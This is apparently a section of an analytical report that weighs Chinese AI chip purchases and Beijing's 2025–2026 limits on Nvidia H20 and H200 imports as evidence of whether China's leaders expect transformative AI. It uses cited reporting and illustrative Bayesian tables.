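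However, Chinese internet companies have subsidised services to win users before, as Liang himself pointed out, so an expectation of very large returns is not the only possible explanation for the purchases. Even a company that expects very large returns may not expect transformative AI. It could expect AI to be worth as much as search advertising, and buy accordingly, without expecting a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

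### High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s

High-Flyer, the Chinese quantitative hedge fund that later created DeepSeek, built a cluster of Nvidia A100s in 2021, before the chatbot boom. The A100 was then Nvidia's best accelerator, and American rules did not stop Chinese funds from buying it until 2022.

The purchase is well documented. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s built in 2021. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an interview with Liang for the Chinese outlet Waves, puts the investment at 1 billion yuan, or about $15,500 per chip, which is plausible if it includes servers and networking. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia processors in 2021 as a side project. The cluster has only as much computing power as about 3,150 H100s, but in 2023 no more than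 five companies in China had over 10,000 accelerators, according to a Chinese press report that Yu cites.

The company was running the chips, so they weren't a stockpile in the sense used here, although the interviewer called them one. An and colleagues report a year of hardware failures from the cluster.

Liang told Yu that the fund had grown from one card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and later 10,000, "mainly driven by curiosity" about the limits of AI. He said trading alone would have needed only a few cards. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had made clear to him that progress would need a lot of computing power. When asked what kind of model DeepSeek would build, he said, "We're going to do AGI." He could not give a commercial reason for the cluster and compared it to a piano bought for a family that can afford one and wants to play.

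Liang's case seems to support the argument, since the same person held the belief and made the purchase. But he gave the interview in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, when he was recruiting for a new AI company, and people tend to remember their past purchases as more far-sighted than they were. A business partner told the Financial Times that when they first met, Liang talked about a 10,000-chip cluster to train his own models. This supports Liang's account, although the partner was also speaking years later and said Liang couldn't explain his vision.

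The design of the cluster is better evidence, because the engineers had to settle it in 2021. They chose a cheaper version of the A100 because most popular models then had fewer than a billion parameters and didn't need much memory. By their own figures, the cluster cost about half as much as one built from Nvidia's standard servers, and each chip ran at about 83% of the standard version's speed. They left room for faster links between chips and added them "when the LLM era arrived". So they seem to have built mainly for ordinary machine learning, while treating large language models as a possibility worth a little extra design work.

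High-Flyer trades by machine learning, so it also had some commercial use for the chips, although Liang says it needed only a few. If its business gave it a 30% chance of building such a cluster even without expecting transformative AI, the 77% in the table's bottom row falls to 39%. That is still nearly double the prior of 20%, and a much larger increase than the later surges produce.

Liang's later conduct makes his belief more credible. In July 2024 he guessed that AGI could take two, five or ten years, and said DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. According to the South China Morning Post, he himself invested about 20 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion) in the company's first outside funding round in May 2026 and restated the AGI goal to investors.

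More detailed remarks attributed to Liang from that period need caution because he has not confirmed the recording they come from. Momentum Works published a translation of the recording, which is said to be of his meeting with investors. The speaker says that each new model should first of all help DeepSeek build the next one, and that the company has to earn money to survive. DeepSeek reportedly suspended its next funding round days after comments attributed to Liang went viral (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*).

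### Companies, chipmakers and planners

Liang's beliefs in 2021 are not evidence of what Beijing believed. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to first settle what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China". Different groups of buyers had quite different reasons for buying.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are private companies that sell advertising, cloud computing and entertainment. They disagree about AGI, so they can't all share the state's view of it. They also ordered Nvidia chips in 2025 while Beijing was discouraging some of those purchases.

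Huawei is also private, but much closer to the leadership. American Affairs describes it as the centre of a network of about 2,000 chip companies, with backing from Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, the state planning commission and Xi Jinping. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants China's chip industry to be roughly 70% self-sufficient by 2028. Huawei is thought to have taken most of the imported memory, but Ren plays down AGI. According to Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, he has argued that China should use AI to solve practical problems and leave the philosophical questions about AGI to the Americans. Ren sells equipment for practical uses, which may influence his view.

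State-owned chipmakers bought most of the tools, and they are expected to meet targets the government set in 2015. One target was for Chinese factories to supply 70% of the chips used in China by 2025. They supplied about 30%, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. That shortfall gave the government reason to keep buying tools even if AI had never been a consideration.

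On the other side, American Affairs finds that competition with the United States in AI is now the stronger force behind China's effort to make its own tools, and that nobody in China still thinks of semiconductors as separate from AI. So some of the state's chip spending since about 2025 probably reflects high hopes for AI. But the state isn't a single buyer either, and the spending is hard to read as a shared forecast because officials disagree about who should get the money. The industry ministry, which oversees the $47 billion third phase of the national chip fund, wants to support many companies and resents Huawei's influence, while Ding and the planners back Huawei.

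### AGI in Beijing's plans

The dispute over whether China's leaders expect AGI soon is partly about translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks without matching people at most of them.

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the most forceful case that Beijing is pursuing AGI. It traces the goal from the 2017 national AI plan, which listed theory for general AI models among its research aims, to a Beijing research institute founded in 2020 to build "general intelligent agents". In 2023 the city of Beijing adopted measures to explore new paths to AGI, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. Jamestown concludes that Chinese leaders see frontier research and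 the spread of AI through the economy as parts of one strategy, so evidence that they want AI in factories doesn't count against the view that they want AGI.

That last point is right, and many sceptics miss it. Jamestown's reading of the documents is weaker, because it often takes broad phrases as references to AGI. It treats the targets for AI agents and smart devices as targets for "applied AGI", and it concedes that Xi did not use the term in his 2018 speech on AI. It also cites no statement by a leader about when AGI will arrive.

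ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites evidence against this case. The Politburo used the disputed term in the spring of 2023, but a couple of months later an article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, defined it as AI that could do many tasks and called such AI an early-stage technology. When the industry ministry then funded projects under the same heading, it asked for data centres with 1,024 processors and listed the field alongside the metaverse. ChinaTalk judges that the Skeptic has the stronger argument, especially on government policy.

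Other analysts have reached similar conclusions about different periods. At China's annual legislative session in 2024, most delegates regarded AGI as a distant goal, though some had cheered for a moonshot the year before, according to a ChinaTalk account quoted by AEI. A contributor to Stanford's DigiChina *Forum* read Xi's April 2025 session as a sign that China thinks it can win by adopting AI, without having to win a race to AGI. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official, also thinks Beijing sees AI as something to exploit now, according to WMAL's (2025) summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

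The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is the main policy for AI adoption. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, opens the plan by calling for "a revolutionary leap in productive forces" and a profound change in the relations of production. Taken literally, this comes close to transformative AI, though a government could expect that kind of change from widespread use of ordinary AI, without AGI. Chinese planners also use Marxist vocabulary for many technologies, and the plan's measurable targets are about adoption. The cabinet expects the resulting "intelligent economy" by 2035, a timeline that gives no one a reason to stockpile chips this year.

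The current five-year plan, adopted in March 2026, goes further by encouraging work on several kinds of AI and asking researchers to explore paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Qian points out that the next sentence deals with general-purpose large models separately, so the drafters apparently meant AGI rather than "general-purpose AI". They gave it less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, according to the post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, and left it out of the summary. AI News reports that the plan also groups AI with quantum computing, biotechnology and energy. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

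Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 is the best recent evidence that this may be changing. He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and spoke of the risk of losing control of AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. ChinaTalk's Believer had argued a year earlier that nobody worries about catastrophe from a technology they think will stay weak. But Arcesati finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders mean the same thing by losing control as Western safety researchers do, because the party also uses "control" for political control and for the use of domestic technology.

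Judging by this record, China's leaders take AGI more seriously in 2026 than they did in 2023, and consider it worth some research. There is no public evidence that they expect AGI within a few years. They could be hiding this, but a national project to build AGI would be hard to hide because it would need many chips in a few places.

### Purchases that would tell the explanations apart

Some kinds of purchase would be much more likely under one explanation than under the others.

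| Purchase | Belief in transformative AI | Fear of a cutoff | Commercial demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large purchase with no deadline in sight | Likely | Unlikely | Likely only if services are growing |
| A price far above what the chips can earn | Likely | Possible, to avoid a worse loss | Unlikely |
| Chips gathered for one very large training run | Likely | No effect | Unlikely, unless the model will sell |

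High-Flyer's cluster is the clearest example of a purchase made without an export-control deadline. Since 2022, Chinese buyers of foreign chips have always had some American rule to worry about, so it is almost impossible to tell whether their purchases reflect expectations for AI or fear of losing access. Chinese-made accelerators avoid this problem because Washington can't ban their sale inside China. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own Zhenwu 810E chips, and at least nine Chinese companies have passed 10,000 shipments or orders, according to CSIS. Customers also kept buying Huawei's cards while prices rose, so they evidently want the computing power itself, not only insurance against export controls. But the government presses companies to buy Chinese chips, and the sales could reflect demand for existing products such as chatbots rather than belief in AGI.

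Prices are harder to judge. In October 2026 sellers were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s. If the server is in use 70% of the time for four years, its owner has to earn about $4.60 per chip for each hour of use to recover that price, before electricity. Rental prices in China would show whether customers pay that much. That buyers refused the RTX 6000D in 2025 suggests they consider value for money, and even High-Flyer's engineers set out to halve the cost of their cluster.

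The Skeptic argues that Chinese companies were held back from very large training runs by a lack of belief in them, not a lack of chips. The evidence, from early 2025, is that no Chinese company was building a cluster of 100,000 chips, although China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024. But that count overstates the computing power available to any one company. The chips belonged to many companies, and if most were H20s, a million of them had the arithmetic speed of only 150,000 H100s.

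Even so, there was enough computing power for some very large training runs. Yang Zhilin, the founder of the Chinese startup Moonshot, said in an interview translated by ChinaTalk that he was confident of reaching a model trained with 10^26 operations within a year. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At a third of that speed, 39,000 H100s would finish Yang's model in 90 days. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought in 17 times as much computing power as those chips provide by the end of 2025.

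DeepSeek, the company with the clearest belief in transformative AI, had the equivalent of only about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips in mid-2026, most of them delivered in the previous two months. These figures come from unconfirmed minutes of Liang's investor meeting, which Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. According to the minutes, Liang also said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on computing. In the recording that Momentum Works translated, he complains that far too many Chinese companies build their own foundation models, which spreads the country's resources thin, while only about three do so in the United States.

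## Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports as evidence of what the state expects

The Chinese government's decisions may be clearer evidence of expectations for AI than companies' chip orders, which could reflect high hopes for AI, fear of losing a supplier, or both. Since mid-2025 the government has kept out chips that Washington was willing to license and that Chinese companies wanted to buy.

### From the H20 to the H200

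Beijing responded coolly when Washington promised in July 2025 to license the H20 again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. In August, Bloomberg reported, officials urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. Washington attached a 15% fee to the sales that month, while China publicly played down its interest, according to a16z Podcast's *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim*.

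China gave up little by refusing the H20, which was a weak chip. The H200, which Trump offered in December 2025, is more than six times as powerful, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. Even so, CSIS reports that Beijing encouraged companies to boycott American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and planned to cap imports of advanced ones. By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that month that the company had earned nothing from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports.

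Beijing began to ease its limits in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they needed and why (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). The total might stay under 200,000. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reports that companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. Officials intended the H200s for training and wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

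Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips were slow. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, citing the Financial Times, says the state planning commission had to approve every purchase. Regulators also told buyers to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

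| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sales to China for which chip companies sought US licences, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Sales Washington approved | 879,868 |
| Beijing's reported ceiling for H200s | Possibly under 200,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 |
| H200s known to have reached the mainland | About 10,000 for each of several large companies |

The American figures come from records that a House committee released in November, as summarised in Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The figures include AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. Washington approved only about a quarter of the requested sales, so Beijing was not the only obstacle. Alibaba sought about 950,000 chips and got permission for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

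On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

### Who owns the chips in Hong Kong

Chinese companies had probably not paid for most of the 600,000 chips that Reuters described as a stockpile. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1% in the previous quarter. Sales over the two quarters totalled less than $3.5 billion, or under $6,000 for each chip in Hong Kong. An H20, which has less than a sixth of the computing power, cost about $12,000.

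So Nvidia probably still owned most of the stock, which agrees with the Financial Times report in August that it was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. The count comes from two unnamed people, and neither government nor Nvidia has confirmed it, according to *China ‘isn't buying’ Nvidia chips. Why are some Americans so rattled?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

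The price of an H200 server on the mainland had tripled in a year, so weak demand does not explain the stock. CNA reported that by the end of October sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not license for China.

### What Beijing gave up

Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports are more direct evidence of the state's beliefs than company orders are, partly because the state made the decision itself. Fear of a cutoff also can't explain the limits the way it explains early buying. A government that only wanted to prepare for the next American ban would have let the chips in while it could, as its own companies wished.

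The limits also immediately deprived Chinese companies of computing power. An H200 matches an H100 in arithmetic speed, so the chips in Hong Kong equal about 600,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that clusters rented abroad hold about 1.2 million H100e, a third of the capacity that Chinese companies can use to train the most advanced models. The Hong Kong chips would add a sixth to the total capacity of about 3.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

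Beijing may have thought the loss smaller than that, because its companies could get computing power by other routes. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented capacity made up 24% of China's AI computing and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but Washington returned the applications without acting on them. Beijing could therefore refuse chip imports and still expect its companies to train large models in countries such as Malaysia.

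### Why a government would turn the chips away

Just after Trump's offer, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, asked in *Has the Chinese government figured out the fact that GPUs ≠ AGI?* whether Beijing had realised that more chips won't lead to AGI and that hardware bought now will quickly lose value. He offers this only as a "maybe", alongside protectionism, gray-market supply and fear of hidden functions, as a possible reason for the import limits.

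The July exemption for training counts against his view, because it would be odd for officials to exempt training if they thought larger training runs led nowhere. But Chinese chips are furthest behind in training, so the exemption shows only that officials wanted Chinese models to stay competitive.

Beijing may expect AI to matter enormously, but late enough for China to build its own chip supply first. CSIS quotes an unnamed speaker who considers escaping the American "chokehold" more important than any temporary advance. Analysts told Feng's newspaper that the July easing was a "middle-ground solution" to buy time for Chinese chipmakers. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, argued on 3 December that Beijing wants to secure Nvidia's chips for now but push the company out in the long run, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S.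 AI Chips* (2026).

The timing depends on how quickly protection helps local chipmakers grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China makes 40 units of computing power a year and can import another 60. With free imports, domestic production grows 30% a year. If the state limits imports to 10 units a year, local chipmakers gain customers and domestic production grows 60% a year.

| New computing power in year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
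|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free imports | 100 | 112 | 128 | 148 | 174 |
| Limited imports | 50 | 74 | 112 | 174 | 272 |

Limiting imports leaves the country with less new capacity for three years and less accumulated capacity for four. A government would let the chips in if it expected AI to decide the balance of power in year 3, but would limit imports if it expected this in year 10. Fear of a cutoff strengthens the case for limits, because if Washington stopped all sales at the start of year 3, the country would add 102 units that year with limits and 68 with free imports.

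The weak point is the assumption that protection doubles the growth rate. In 2026 Huawei had enough customers but too little memory, and limiting Nvidia imports could not increase its memory supply. Protection may still help with software, because engineers who have to use Huawei's chips learn to program them. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

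**Dependence and hidden functions.** Washington reversed itself on the H20 within months and then offered the much better H200, so Chinese buyers can't depend on the supply. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Chinese online commentary treats the H200 as a way to profit from old technology and make China dependent again, though Alibaba and ByteDance still hoped to buy it. Nvidia's unexplained halt in November illustrates these concerns.

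Beijing has also cited cybersecurity. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong fits that concern because it keeps them out of mainland networks. CSIS says the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators in 2024 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, which fits the same concern. But officials who believed the H200 had a hidden off switch would probably not have let ByteDance and Tencent take 10,000 each. Officials may consider a commercial training cluster less sensitive than a telephone network.

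Beijing may be limiting Nvidia imports to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The Straits Times reports that officials feared a flood of American processors would hold back China's chip industry. Officials also prefer Chinese chips for inference, which reserves a large and growing market for local suppliers. TrendForce, cited by CSIS, projects that those suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. The July easing fits this motive, because it came when soaring demand had outrun what local suppliers could deliver. So far, this motive is hard to distinguish from a plan to become self-sufficient before AI becomes decisive, since both would lead to the same limits.

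Beijing may be limiting imports partly to bargain with Washington. The research firm Rhodium Group took Washington's reversal on the H20 as an implicit admission that Chinese pressure, through raw-material licences and antitrust investigations, had worked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) lists selective approval of imports among Beijing's sources of leverage. Beijing turned down the H20 in August 2025, and four months later Washington offered the H200. The refusal may not have prompted the offer, because Nvidia's chief executive had been lobbying for it for months.

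If Beijing were limiting imports to bargain, it would have to let the chips in on some terms, but by mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping. Washington had also just released its rule on rented computing, shortly before Trump was due to travel to China. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* discusses whether Beijing will bet on persuading him to loosen controls again.

### How far the refusal should move an observer

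Bayes' rule applies to the refusal as it did to the purchases. An observer might start with a 20% chance that China's leaders expect transformative AI within a few years. How the refusal should change that estimate depends on why they refused. All the likelihoods below are invented.

| Main reason for the refusal | Chance of refusing if they expect it soon | Chance if they don't | Probability after the refusal |
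|---|---|---|---|
| They see no hurry | 20% | 50% | 9% |
| Protecting Huawei | 30% | 50% | 13% |
| Bargaining | 40% | 50% | 17% |
| Fear of dependence or hidden functions | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| The same fear, made worse by AI's importance | 60% | 50% | 23% |

In the top row, a government that expected the decisive years for AI to come soon would rarely turn down a sixth more training capacity, so the refusal cuts the probability that Beijing expects this by more than half. A government protecting Huawei would give up some of that protection if time were short, though perhaps not all of it. Fear of hidden functions might be equally strong whatever the government expects, in which case the refusal is not evidence about its expectations for AI. The fear could even be stronger in a government with high hopes for AI, because a hidden off switch matters more in chips that run the economy, and the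 refusal would then slightly raise the probability.

Beijing's leaders may still expect a lot from AI even if the chance that they expect transformative AI soon drops from 20% to 9%. This example splits the remaining 80% equally between expecting it later and not expecting it at all. If leaders who expect it later would refuse the chips 60% of the time, and those who don't expect it at all would refuse them 40% of the time, the refusal raises the chance that they expect it later from 40% to about 55%. The chance that they don't expect it at all falls from 40% to 36%.

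The July exemption raises the probability that China's leaders expect transformative AI soon. If leaders who expected it would have allowed some chips for training 60% of the time, and other leaders 40% of the time, the estimate rises from 9% back to 13%. Officials may also have misjudged how scarce computing power was, which would have made them more likely to refuse imports whatever they believed about AI.

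### Buying the machines, refusing the chips

Beijing limited imports of Nvidia chips but supported purchases of chipmaking tools with state funds, and state-owned chipmakers did most of the buying. The two policies are consistent if the government's rule is to import what China can't make and limit imports that compete with what it can. Under that rule, it would support buying immersion lithography machines, which help Chinese chipmakers, and limit Nvidia chips, which take sales from them.

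The state mostly treats other goods the same way, preferring Chinese suppliers where they are competent. CSIS says domestic toolmakers' share of the Chinese equipment market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and they now supply 40% of the etching and thin-film market. China can't yet make HBM in volume, and Chinese negotiators asked Washington to loosen its HBM controls. Chinese chips can replace the H200 for inference but not for training, which may be why officials allowed it only for training. The RTX PRO 5500 is a possible exception. It is mainly an inference card, yet Beijing reportedly signalled in September that it might permit it, perhaps because Chinese suppliers could not meet the demand.

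A government can follow such a rule without any particular view of AI, but the choice is some evidence of when its leaders expect AI to matter. An accelerator can be in use within weeks of arriving, while a lithography machine may need a new factory and years of practice before it yields good chips. Leaders who expected AI to transform the balance of power by 2028 would have wanted the accelerators at least as much as the machines.

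The planning commission, which vetted the H200 purchases, and the industry ministry disagree about which chipmakers to support, so the limits may also reflect their separate aims rather than a single strategy.

The American rule on rented computing, in force since 19 November, has made Beijing's refusal of Nvidia imports more damaging to Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that Tencent's Martin Lau told analysts the lost access "sets everyone back in China", and that Alibaba's Eddie Wu said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. State media responded by urging more self-reliance, and Global Times' *Jensen Huang saga to speed China’s AI self-reliance* calls domestic substitution a necessity. By early December Beijing had announced no large-scale approval of H200 imports. If it now admits the chips in Hong Kong, it probably refused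 them earlier because it assumed companies could keep renting abroad. If it leaves them there while Chinese laboratories postpone new models, the case that it sees no hurry becomes much stronger.
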